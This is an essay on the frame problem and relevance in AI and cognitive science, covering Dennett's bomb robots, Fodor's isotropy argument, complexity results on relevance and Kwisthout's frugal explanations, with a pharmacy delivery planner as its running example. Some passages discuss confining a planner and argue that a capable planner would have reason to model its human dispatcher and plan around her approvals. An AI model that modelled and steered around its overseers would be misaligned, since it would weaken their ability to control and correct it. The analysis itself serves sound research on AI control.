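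A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its database but did not infer that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

The designers build their next robot, R1D1, to deduce the side effects of its actions. It deduces that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. So the designers build another robot, R2D1, with a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", and the bomb goes off again.

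Chow separates the computational problem of how a reasoner limits what it considers from the epistemological problem of how it comes to consider mostly the right things. R1 acted in time but missed the fact that mattered. R1D1 had no limit on what it considered. R2D1 could recognize an irrelevant implication only after deriving it, so it did all of R1D1's work and also kept a list of implications to ignore.

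More accurate knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett supposes that the robot knew the probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels would make an audible noise and a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on the wagon. It would still have had to pick out the fact about the bomb from all the others before the explosion. This is why Dennett denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, the problem of what past experience justifies us in believing about the future.

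A programmer who thought these robots were simply badly designed could fix both with familiar AI methods, but the fixes would work in this room because a designer had already thought about wagons and bombs. R1 made the same mistake as a planner that leaves the parcels at the depot when the van drives off, and a rule that things on a wagon move with it would correct that. R1D1 reasoned forwards from its action to anything that followed. It could instead have started from its goal, a working battery, and considered only what might destroy the battery.

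The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank had a more general method of storing stereotypes of common situations. A robot with a stereotype for kitchens would check certain things in any kitchen and assume the rest was normal. Dennett objected that such programs do well while the world matches their stereotypes, but otherwise behave like insects stuck in a routine until a designer adds a provision for the new case. John McCarthy, in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), thought that the narrow frame problem was essentially solved and that the general one needed a different name. But he agreed that existing programs were brittle. They performed well in a limited domain because they were specialized, and a program that had drawn only true conclusions might start drawing false ones when someone added a true fact.

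### Fodor's argument, step by step

Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty went deeper than the design of robots. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, suggested that it might put thinking itself beyond the reach of cognitive science, and he defended versions of the argument for another 25 years. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any belief could turn out to be relevant to any other, and how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs.
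2. Planning relies on judging what to believe in this way.
3. A computation can finish in a reasonable time only if it draws on a restricted store of information.
4. Therefore, general planning is not a computation of that kind.

Fodor called the property of being potentially relevant to anything *isotropy*. Chow gives the example of two seemingly unrelated beliefs, one about a football result and the other about whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. If the friend's team was playing, and he drinks heavily whenever it wins, the result is good evidence about the fridge. Nobody could discover this connection by examining the two beliefs on their own, because it depends on other beliefs about the friend.

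The claim about the whole system of beliefs is separate from the claim about relevance. Scientists may prefer a theory because it is simpler or because it requires them to change less of what they believe, and both depend on their other beliefs. *Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor, describes such features as belonging to a sentence only in relation to a larger plan. The same three o'clock stop at the hospital simplifies a schedule that already has a van nearby and complicates one that doesn't. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) also treat this "globality" as a different problem from relevance. A program could have every relevant fact and still need to compare whole schedules.

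Fodor thought the problem arises whenever people have to adjust their beliefs to a new situation, whether or not they caused it. Planners can't avoid it because they choose actions based on what they believe will follow. His example in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) is a chess player, whose move depends on whether she is trying to win, what she believes about the board, and what she believes her opponent believes.

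The premise about a restricted store comes from Fodor's account of perception. He thought the mind contained *modules*, which are like special-purpose computers, each with its own database. A module is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning it can't use some of the information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has just measured them. Similarly, people blink when a friend jabs a finger towards their eyes, even if they're sure the friend won't touch them. Modules can be fast because they have little to search, and Fodor thought animals were safer if what they saw didn't depend on what they wanted to see.

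Fodor argued that a thinker may need any belief at any time. But a computation operates on the form of its symbols, and a belief's relevance is not part of its form. Determining which beliefs are relevant could mean consulting the entire belief system, which would take far too long. Yet people plan quickly, so Fodor concluded that they can't be doing it by computation as he understood the term. He also proposed, as his "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", that the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it.

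### Hamlet's problem and the fridgeon

Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The pharmacy could have its program send out the best schedule it has found after thirty seconds, but the program would have no way to check whether the facts it hadn't reached would have changed the schedule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a robot can safely assume the rest of the world is unchanged only once it has revised every belief that its action affects, and the puzzle is how it could ever determine that it had. Chow similarly objects that the advice to stop when a plan is good enough doesn't explain how a planner decides what is good enough or recognizes that its plan qualifies.

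A planner could save time by assuming that an action leaves most things as they were, but whether that is true depends on which properties the planner lists. Fodor illustrated this by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on or off changes a property of every particle.

The pharmacy's vans provide a less peculiar example. When van 2 drives off, its distance from nearly every building in town changes. How many entries the program must update depends on what the designer decided to store. If the program stores the van's position, it has one entry to update, but if it stores the van's distance from each of its 34 places, it may have 34.

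The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the fridgeon with an older puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He defined "grue" as true of green things before some future date and of blue things after it. Every green emerald found so far is also grue, so the same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the second implies that emeralds will be blue after that date. In both puzzles, a sensible rule gives good results only when the vocabulary it uses is suitable.

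*Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) gives a good reply to the fridgeon example. Nothing further follows from the fact that a particle is a fridgeon. But if you infer that some food has been in a fridge, you can also infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and draw further conclusions from that. A mind that prefers concepts with useful consequences will therefore have a concept of refrigeration but not of fridgeons. The test isn't perfect. Sperber and Wilson admit that astrology has many consequences too, but they think that cognition mostly serves an organism through roughly true theories that help it control its surroundings.

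This explains, without relying on anyone's list, why some variables are worth having. But it doesn't favour variables from any particular domain. Whether the dispatcher has approved a schedule determines whether the vans leave, which orders arrive and the program's score. By Sperber and Wilson's test, her approval is a variable well worth having in a delivery program.

### Whether a rational thinker uses all the evidence

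Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem with McCarthy, retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who quote Hayes, accept that they haven't solved Fodor's version of the problem, but doubt that anyone needs to.

Fodor held that a process is irrational if it reaches conclusions without using all the relevant evidence available to it. Sperber and Wilson reply that people never use all the relevant evidence, and would form far fewer beliefs if they tried. In their example, you are choosing what to cook for Granny. You decide on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food, loves a restaurant that specializes in it, and has complained that you always serve her kedgeree. You have forgotten that she once said good veal was impossible to find. You also know much more about her tastes that you didn't consider, and you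 could have asked everyone who ever ate with her.

Sperber and Wilson define a piece of information as more relevant the more it changes what you believe and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it tells you more for about the same effort. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that makes you work out whether 49 is the square root of 2207.

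Nobody can calculate the relevance of every fact in advance, since the calculation would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson suggest that people start with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. This works better than chance because evolution and learning have shaped what people easily notice and remember. A snake, for example, attracts attention and brings to mind other facts about snakes. A person usually has several lines of thought competing for attention, and can decide when to stop by putting more effort into those that are producing results and dropping those that aren't. Sperber and Wilson accept that some good ideas will be lost this way, and remark that an isolated thinker has no chance of making a true scientific discovery.

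Fodor used science as his model for thought, and several critics consider this his main mistake. In *So how does the mind work* (2005), Steven Pinker objects that Fodor equates everyday inference with what scientists have achieved together over millennia. In *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* (2008), Deise argues that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that nobody could satisfy. Chow defends a weaker version of the comparison in *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016), concluding that everyday thought resembles science, but not quite in the way Fodor claimed.

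These replies remove a demand that no planner could meet, but they don't explain how people so often find the evidence that matters. Sperber and Wilson rely on how memory is organized to explain this, but they say they have no theory of memory of their own.

Planning may also need less certainty than Fodor supposed. Dennett suggests that people seldom trap themselves by their own actions partly because they check their progress as they go. If the pharmacy's program wrongly assumes at nine that the bridge is open, it can correct its schedule at ten, when word of the closure comes in from a van. Correcting a mistake later wouldn't have helped R1, which had only one chance. In chess, the premise that anything can be relevant to anything is false, as programs that represent only the board have shown.

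### Searching quickly and knowing what to search for

Other critics reject the premise that a computation can be fast only if its store of information is restricted. According to Chow, the philosophers Richard Samuels and Peter Carruthers argue that a fast process can have access to all the stored information, provided it *uses* only a small amount. Web search engines do this with an index, which saves them from reading every page. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a search for "banana" and "mandolin", which takes a fraction of a second to find the pages that mention both among several billion.

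This is a strong reply to the claim about speed. With an index, the pharmacy's program could retrieve everything it had stored about the northern bridge without going through the orders. But it would first have to select the bridge as something to look up. In the search engine example, the person typing, not the search engine, works out that bananas and mandolins matter to the task.

Rules of thumb, or heuristics, might supply the search terms. Fodor objected that a planner would then need to decide which heuristic to use, then how to decide that, and so on. Hubert Dreyfus saw a similar regress in recognizing contexts. Chow finds Fodor's objection unconvincing, because a few simple cues could trigger a heuristic without any decision. For example, a message containing the word "closed" could make the program check its routes. He is more troubled by how the heuristics come to be good. Samuels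 and the philosopher Eric Lormand point to programs that already work, but Chow replies that the programmers had decided beforehand what was relevant to what.

That reply is weaker against programs that learn. The Sokoban network learned to plan around the boxes that mattered, though nobody had specified which ones to consider before a push. However, its designers chose what information it received, and a Sokoban board contains everything that can affect the puzzle, so the network never had to look beyond the board for what was relevant.

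### Minds made of modules

Fodor believed that perception was modular and thought was not. Others argued that thought was modular too. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, describes his own version of this view as "extremist". *Moderately Massive Modularity* places it at the far end of a range that begins with Fodor. If the whole mind consists of specialized systems, no single process has to search everything a person knows.

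The difficulty is explaining how such a mind combines ideas from different subjects, as the football example requires. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers suggests that it uses language, since a sentence can combine the results of separate modules. A further system generates new sentences as suppositions, and people judge these with principles they already use to interpret conversation and to decide whether to believe what others tell them. Carruthers thinks a computer could carry out each step in a reasonable time.

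Some people who believe in modules don't think they are encapsulated. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module by its specialized function, so a module can use information from elsewhere.

The difference matters a great deal for confinement. Fodor's visual module comes close to what the pharmacy wants. It does a difficult job well, and it has no access to the fact that the two lines are equal, even though that fact would make it more accurate. A route planner with access only to its own database would be confined in the same way, provided that its inputs didn't include messages from the dispatcher. A planner with a specialized function but open access would not be confined, and neither would a group of encapsulated modules that could pass sentences to one another. For example, one module might predict traffic and another might interpret the dispatcher's emails,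 each staying within its own subject, while the system as a whole planned around her.

### What isotropy means for a list made in advance

Dennett quotes a puzzle from McCarthy in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that there is no bridge in the puzzle, he answers that nothing in it rules one out, and then suggests a helicopter. He is being obtuse, because everyone knows that a puzzle should be solved using only what it describes. A real traveller, though, would be just as foolish to ignore a bridge because it wasn't on her list of options.

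If isotropy holds, then outside puzzles and games, any list that leaves something out may omit something a task needs. The designer of the pharmacy's program might add bridges, road works and football matches, and the vans could still be late because of a film crew. She can't solve this by thinking harder, because what matters depends on circumstances she doesn't yet know about.

But Fodor's argument for isotropy shows at most that any fact could be relevant to any other under some set of background beliefs. Given the beliefs a planner actually has, the connection may be too unlikely to be worth checking, so the argument doesn't show that a good planner should usually consider it.

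A program can reasonably leave out each of many facts and still often miss one that matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pharmacy's program leaves out 10,000 facts, and that each has an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of affecting the deliveries on a given morning. A daily check of any one fact would find it relevant about once in 274 years. At one second each, checking them all would take nearly three hours, and the vans should be out by then. Yet the chance that at least one of them matters on a given morning is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%.

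A planner could respond to those failures by looking for the cause only after something has gone wrong, gradually widening its model. It could also keep its fixed list and accept the late deliveries, as the visual system keeps its illusions. Isotropy doesn't determine which of these a capable planner will do. But the film crew is a remote possibility, while the dispatcher's decisions affect the deliveries every morning, so a program that was free to add variables would have an ordinary reason to include her whether or not Fodor is right.

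## The computational cost of finding what is relevant

Fodor's argument depends on the claim that searching a whole system of beliefs for the relevant ones would take far too long. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can make such claims precise.

### What NP-hardness means

In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is slow because when n is 60, it needs about 10¹⁸ steps, compared with 216,000 for a method that takes n³ steps.

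A problem can have an enormous number of possible answers and still be easy. There are very many routes from the pharmacy's depot to a patient's home, but a route planner finds the shortest one almost instantly by building it up from the shortest routes to nearer corners. Sharing out 33 orders among six vans, which allows about 5 × 10²⁵ arrangements, seems harder. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed schedule delivers everything on time, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds such a schedule when one exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way.

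A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The usual proof translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, illustrate this with a parent who must plan a difficult schedule and whose child is colouring a map with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. If the parent could easily turn her schedule into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule, then a fast way to colour maps would also be a fast way to plan schedules. Such a translation exists and scheduling is NP-hard, so map colouring is NP-hard too.

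An NP-hard problem has no fast general method unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, late November 2026) describes the question as unsolved.

NP-hardness is also a *worst-case* property. It rules out a fast method that is right for every input, but most of the inputs people care about may still be easy. The June 2026 blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, even though the codes that a proof of P = NP would threaten have not been broken.

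### What has been proved about relevance

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones directly influence which and a table of probabilities for each variable. The pharmacy might use one to work out why a van is late. Some variables, such as which driver has the van, will be *intermediate*, meaning that the program neither observes them nor needs to explain them. To compare explanations exactly, the program has to account for every combination of these variables' values, and thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations. Methods that use the network's structure can often, but not always, avoid listing them all.

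Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, quoted in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), treat both results as grounds for rejecting these networks as models of human thought. Kwisthout (2014) states in *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* that finding the most probable explanation is also NP-hard, even approximately. All these results apply to using an existing network and leave out the computation needed to decide what to put in it.

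Other results concern relevance itself, using logic instead of probabilities. Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, give the example of a sailor who finds on a Wednesday that nobody is racing. His rules are that either calm weather or a storm on a Wednesday stops the race, and that it rains on Wednesdays. An explanation is *minimal* if every part of it is necessary. Here the minimal explanations are "Wednesday and calm" and "Wednesday and storm". A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, so calm and storm are relevant but rain isn't.

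Deciding whether a hypothesis is relevant is easy when there are only four. For logical theories in general, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved that it is harder than the problems in NP, on standard assumptions. It would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. *On the Complexity of Second-Best Abductive Explanations* (Liberatore and Schaerf, 2018) explains that checking a proposed explanation takes only a few logical tests, while deciding relevance requires searching through many possible explanations for one that contains the hypothesis.

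Relevance can be hard to determine even when the theory is restricted to simple if-then rules. In some such cases, finding an explanation is easy but finding one that contains a particular hypothesis is NP-hard. A reasoner that finds an explanation quickly may therefore still be unable to determine quickly whether a given fact was relevant. These are again worst-case results, and Schmidt and colleagues consider the basic relevance problems to be within reach of modern solvers.

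### Sampling what seems irrelevant

Kwisthout proposes a way to reduce computation without discarding any variables. The program divides the intermediate variables into those it treats as relevant and those it treats as irrelevant. It sums over the relevant ones as usual. For the others, it picks values at random, finds the most probable explanation given those values, and repeats this a few times. The explanation it finds most often is its estimate of the *Most Frugal Explanation*, the one that is most probable for the largest number of combinations of the irrelevant variables' values.

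His definition of relevance is partly based on Sperber and Wilson's. The relevance of an intermediate variable I, written R(I), is the fraction of all combinations of values of the other intermediate variables for which changing I can change the most probable explanation. A variable that shifts the probabilities but never changes which explanation is most probable has a relevance of zero.

Kwisthout gives a small network in which his method and the standard one disagree. His numbers could describe a late van that is equally likely to have any of three drivers, the third of whom is new to the town:

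| Explanation | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Driver got lost | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Breakdown | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The standard method averages over the drivers and concludes that the driver got lost. If the program treats the driver as irrelevant, it chooses traffic as the Most Frugal Explanation, because traffic is the best explanation for two drivers out of three. Treating the driver as irrelevant was a mistake. The driver's relevance is 1, the highest possible, because there are no other intermediate variables here and changing the driver changes the best explanation.

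A larger example is ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, which has 13 intermediate variables. When two pressure readings are high, the most probable diagnosis is a loss of blood volume. If the program sums over only the two most relevant variables, it reaches this diagnosis more often than any other, but in only 26% of cases. Summing over seven variables raises that to 75%. With eight, the program reaches this diagnosis whatever values the other five take.

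In general, finding the Most Frugal Explanation is even harder than finding the most probable one. But sampling finds it quickly, with a small chance of error, when four conditions hold:

- The network's connections aren't too tangled.
- Each variable has few possible values.
- The program sums over few relevant variables.
- Most combinations of the other variables' values give the same winner.

The last condition determines how many samples the program needs. If two explanations are competing and the right one wins a random sample with probability p, then an error rate of at most ε requires about

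N ≥ ln(1/√ε) / (p − ½)²

samples. For an error rate of 10%, that is 10 samples when p is 0.85 but 461 when p is 0.55.

Kwisthout tested the method on 91 random networks, each with 30 intermediate variables. When the program treated all of them as irrelevant, its explanation was on average 66% as probable as the best one. Summing over the five most relevant variables raised this to 82%, and summing over about 15 raised it to 91%. In one network, which he presents as typical, summing over the 25 least relevant variables worked about as well as summing over the five most relevant. A program that judges relevance poorly can therefore still find a good explanation, but it may have to sum over several times as many variables.

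The program still needs a source for those judgments. Kwisthout proves that even deciding whether a variable's relevance is above zero is NP-hard, so he suggests estimating it from experience, rules of thumb or a few samples. He acknowledges that his method starts with a given list of candidate explanations. Sampling won't add a variable for the dispatcher if the pharmacy's network lacks one.

If the network does include the dispatcher, the method won't remove her either, because it keeps variables that it classes as irrelevant. Kwisthout counts this as an advantage. In his example, the colour of a missing colleague's coat has no bearing on why he is late for work until news arrives that robbers shot a passer-by they mistook for a policeman. The need to save computation therefore doesn't by itself narrow what a planner models. A planner could spend almost no computation on the dispatcher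 most mornings and still have her in its model when she became useful.

### Facts that matter only together

*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) develops a related idea for showing users what a system's conclusion depended on. MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the standard name for the most probable explanation. A conclusion is *MAP-independent* of an unobserved variable if learning the variable's value, whatever it was, would not change the conclusion. This is less demanding than ordinary statistical independence, which requires that the variable not affect the probabilities at all.

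Suppose the northern bridge is open with probability 0.6. An order will arrive on time with probability 0.6 if the bridge is open and 0.3 if it is closed. The chance of arriving on time is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the program predicts a late delivery. If the program learned that the bridge was open, it would predict an on-time delivery. The prediction therefore depends on whether the bridge is open, even though it usually is.

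Two variables can each pass this test alone but fail it together. In another of Kwisthout's examples, adapted to the vans, the program predicts that an order won't be late. The chance of lateness is 0.42 given only that it is raining and 0.44 given only that there is a football match, so neither fact changes the prediction. Learning only that it is dry, or only that there is no match, doesn't change it either. But if it is raining and there is a match, the chance is 0.6, and the prediction changes.

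A program that tests variables one at a time would wrongly ignore two variables that matter only in combination. Testing thirty yes-or-no variables separately takes at most 60 calculations, while testing every combination could take about a billion. Kwisthout shows that the full test is intractable in general, though manageable for a small set of variables in a network where finding the most probable explanation is already easy. This makes part of Fodor's worry precise, since a fact's relevance can depend on what else is true.

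### Moving the work to evolution

People don't seem to do calculations like these, and several theories of the mind explain why they don't need to. *Resource-rationality* holds that people make the best use of limited time and computing power, which involves weighing the benefit of more thought against the time and effort it takes. The *adaptive toolbox*, associated with Gigerenzer, holds that people rely on simple rules that suit their surroundings. For example, a person can catch a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating the ball's path. Massive modularity, which appeared earlier as a reply to Fodor, holds that thought is divided among specialized systems.

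A toolbox rule for the pharmacy might be: if a message contains "closed", plan a new route; otherwise, if a van is twenty minutes behind, move its last order to another van; otherwise, change nothing. Any computer can apply this rule instantly, but somebody or something first had to discover that these were the right cues. All three theories attribute such shortcuts in good part to evolution.

Rich and colleagues' 2020 paper asks how hard that job is. Their formal problem starts with a set S of situations, a function p that turns each situation s into what the creature perceives, and a score m between 0 and 1 for how good an action is in a situation. The task is to find a mind C, from a permitted class of minds, such that

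(1/|S|) Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v and cost(C) ≤ d,

where the sum covers every situation in S. The mind must achieve an average score of at least v, which can be any number above zero, without costing more than d. The permitted class depends on the theory. A toolbox must ignore all but a few pieces of the information it receives. Each module must do so too, but the modules together may use everything. For resource-rational minds, the cost varies from one mind to another.

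The proof uses a puzzle known to be NP-hard, in which the solver must choose from a list of permitted groups of three so that every item appears exactly once. With six orders, for instance, the solver must find two permitted loads of three that together contain each order once. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a problem of fitting a mind to an environment. A fast way to fit the mind would then solve the puzzle quickly, so no such way exists unless P = NP. They prove this separately for each of the three theories.

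The classically rational mind that these theories were meant to replace considers every action in every situation it might be in and picks the best. A short, fixed program can do this, so such a mind would be easy to evolve, but the creature would face an intractable calculation whenever it had to act. The shortcuts thus shift the hard computation from the moment of decision to the process that builds the mind, which has to find them.

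The 2019 paper shows that finding a good toolbox is still NP-hard when one is certain to exist, when there are only two possible actions, or when the environment changes by a single event, situation or action at a time. Even such gradual change, which evolution seems to handle well, can require rebuilding the whole toolbox, and a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

Rich and colleagues argue that luck is a poor explanation for how evolution could have built good shortcuts, just as 100 tails in a row should make us check whether the coin is fair. A stronger objection than luck is that their proofs cover every possible environment, including ones constructed to encode difficult puzzles. They accept this and say the next step is to identify the features of real environments that make adaptation feasible. Their 2020 paper suggests that the world may be "friendly" to minds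 in this sense. The results leave open whether evolution built good shortcuts, but show that "evolution built them" is an incomplete explanation.

### Whether the result applies to training

Training a neural network also builds relevance judgments in advance. Training can take weeks of computing, after which the network responds in a fraction of a second. The 2019 paper states that its results hold for learning as well as natural selection. In 2024, Iris van Rooij, a co-author of the 2019 paper, went further with several colleagues, arguing that learning humanlike behaviour from data is intractable. In their theorem, a learner sees examples of situations paired with human behaviour and must find a program of limited length that predicts suitable behaviour noticeably better than chance.

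Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof allows the examples to follow almost any pattern, including ones that human behaviour would never produce. The same reasoning would show that a computer can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones, though this is plainly easy. Human behaviour and natural images are highly structured, and a learning system can have built-in tendencies that suit that structure, as some image-recognition networks do. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem leaves open whether learning humanlike behaviour is tractable, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

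This objection seems right, and it also weakens any argument that the toolbox results limit trained planners. The Sokoban network learned which boxes mattered many moves ahead, so at least one trained system has found good shortcuts for a difficult planning problem. The hardness results are no reason to expect that a capable planner could not learn which facts about a delivery town are worth tracking.

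However, a shortcut that works in the training environment may fail elsewhere. The Manhattan taxi network lost track of its position in situations that its training had hardly covered. If the northern bridge never closed while the pharmacy's program was in training, the program may have learned to ignore messages about the bridge, and nothing inside the program would indicate that this had become a mistake.

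What a planner learns about people also depends on its training. A shortcut has to use few cues, but they can come from any subject. If the pharmacy trained its program in a simulator that approved every schedule, nothing in the training would lead the program to learn about the dispatcher. If it trained the program on real mornings, when she rejected some schedules and let others through, the time a schedule reached her could be one of the most useful cues, and a rule that used it would take as little computation to apply as one about bridges.

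## Relevance realization and the relevance judgments of language models

A shortcut works only in some situations, so a planner that relies on shortcuts has to recognize which situation it is in. The pharmacy's rule of replanning when a message contains "closed" works when a driver writes that the bridge is closed. But when a patient writes that she has closed her old account, the rule makes the program replan six vans unnecessarily. The designer could add a second rule to pick out messages about roads, but that rule would also rely on cues, and a message from the Bridge Street Surgery might trigger it by mistake.

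### Dreyfus's regress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that adding rules would never solve this problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a computer looking at a picture. To pick out two dots as eyes, the computer must first recognize a face. To recognize the face, it must first separate the hair and the outline from the shadows, and those features matter only in a setting where faces are likely, such as a home. To recognize the home, it must first treat the people as significant and the clouds as background, which again depends on the setting. If a computer can recognize a context only by its relevant features, and features are relevant only in a context, it has no way to begin recognizing either.

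In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) aims the argument at Marvin Minsky, who hoped that a program could use stored stereotypes of common situations to pick out the facts that normally matter. A program with a stereotype for birthday parties would first have to recognize that it was at one. Dreyfus expected it to need a second stereotype for that, and a third to find the second. Wheeler argues that a blanket limit on the search wouldn't help, because there is no reason to expect the limit to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

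Dreyfus's regress, like the regress of heuristics that Fodor feared, stops if some part of the system responds to a pattern directly. A trained image network finds faces by passing the whole picture through layers of learned weights, and it doesn't have to identify the setting as a home before it can detect eyes. Dreyfus also thought that people respond to situations directly, but he doubted that a fixed set of responses would be enough.

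### The Heideggerian answer

Dreyfus took his own account from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people usually encounter things as equipment for whatever they are doing. A carpenter understands a hammer through nails, building work and the skill of using it, most of which is missing from a database entry stating that hammers are for hammering. Wheeler traces such connections from his computer to his office, the paper he is writing and his career, but also to computer games, arguments with his son about playing them, and football training on Saturdays. A program that had to store all these connections before it could act would have an enormous and perhaps endless job.

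On this view, people don't need the stored version because they are always already in some situation, with skills that prepare them for what usually happens there. An experienced van driver who sees a queue of brake lights turns off before she reaches it, without searching her memory for facts about bridges.

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that worked somewhat like this, repeatedly checking their sensors and keeping no internal description of the world that could go out of date. Dreyfus calls the robots an important advance, but objects that they responded only to the few fixed features their sensors could pick up. He makes a similar objection to Pengi, a program that played a video game with sliding blocks of ice. Its programmers had decided in advance what could matter in the game, so it never had to learn that something new had become relevant.

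Wheeler therefore separates acting well within a familiar context from adapting to new contexts when nobody can say how many there might be. He suggests that special-purpose responses, like those of Brooks's robots, can handle familiar contexts. For adapting to new ones, he looks to systems whose parts continuously influence one another. The Manhattan taxi network, for example, handled familiar contexts better than new ones.

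A planner can't rely on skilled responses alone, though. At nine o'clock, the pharmacy's program has to predict where the vans will be at noon, because no sensor can detect their future positions.

### Relevance realization

*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) argues that people must pick out what is relevant to solve a problem, categorize something or understand a remark. The paper calls this ability *relevance realization* and argues that research across cognitive science repeatedly depends on it without explaining it.

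*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024, with Vervaeke as a co-author) compares relevance to biological fitness. No feature is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. A theory that tried to list the features that make something relevant would therefore fail. Biologists don't need a list of fit traits because natural selection explains how animals come to suit their surroundings. The theory of relevance realization looks for a comparable process in the mind.

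Its proposal is *opponent processing*, in which two tendencies pull against each other and the balance between them shifts with circumstances. In the lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke gives the example of the autonomic nervous system. One branch raises the body's arousal and another lowers it, and between them they keep adjusting it to the surroundings, although neither branch contains a setting for the right level. The theory describes three such oppositions in thinking:

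| Opposed tendencies | What the mind adjusts | A version for the pharmacy's program |
|---|---|---|
| Generality and specialization | How far it compresses experience into general rules or keeps the details of particular cases | One rule for travel times everywhere, or a separate one for each street |
| Exploitation and exploration | How long it stays with what has worked before looking elsewhere | Using the usual route, or trying another to see if it is faster |
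| Focusing and diversifying | How it divides its effort among several goals | Putting all its computing into punctuality, or some into fuel and drivers' hours |

All three involve a tension between efficiency and resilience. A schedule with no slack is efficient on a normal morning but fails when a van breaks down. A mind that ignored unlikely events would also do well until one happened. The best strategy keeps changing, so the mind has to keep testing its strategies against each other and shifting resources to those that are succeeding.

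This avoids Dreyfus's regress, because the program wouldn't have to recognize its context before the balance could shift. A run of late deliveries could be enough to make it explore more. But the theory is closer to a list of settings to adjust than to a method for adjusting them. It doesn't specify how much a program should explore after five late deliveries, or whether it should start with the roads, the drivers or the weather.

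Rival theories seem to have made no more progress. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines active inference, which explains perception and action as ways of reducing errors in the brain's predictions. It concludes that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Dreyfus's criticism to predictive processing, a closely related theory, and finds that some of the difficulties are more acute for that theory.

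None of the oppositions in the table favours one domain over another. Suppose a program explores more whenever its predictions fail. If the dispatcher began rejecting schedules, the program would have as much reason to investigate her decisions as to investigate the traffic.

### Whether an algorithm can do it

Jaeger and colleagues think that only living things realize relevance. They contrast a *small world*, in which every problem is well defined, with the *large world* that organisms live in, where clues are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

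1. To solve a problem by following rules, a reasoner needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a set of features that might matter.
2. In the large world, nobody can list those features in advance. Their number is indefinite and they have no property in common. Searching for the right set by rules would require another set to search in, and so on.
3. An algorithm always works inside a frame that someone else has supplied through its code, its data or its computing environment.
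4. Organisms manage to frame problems for themselves because they have goals of their own. They must keep rebuilding their bodies to stay alive, so some things are good for them and others bad.
5. Therefore no algorithm can completely capture how organisms realize relevance.

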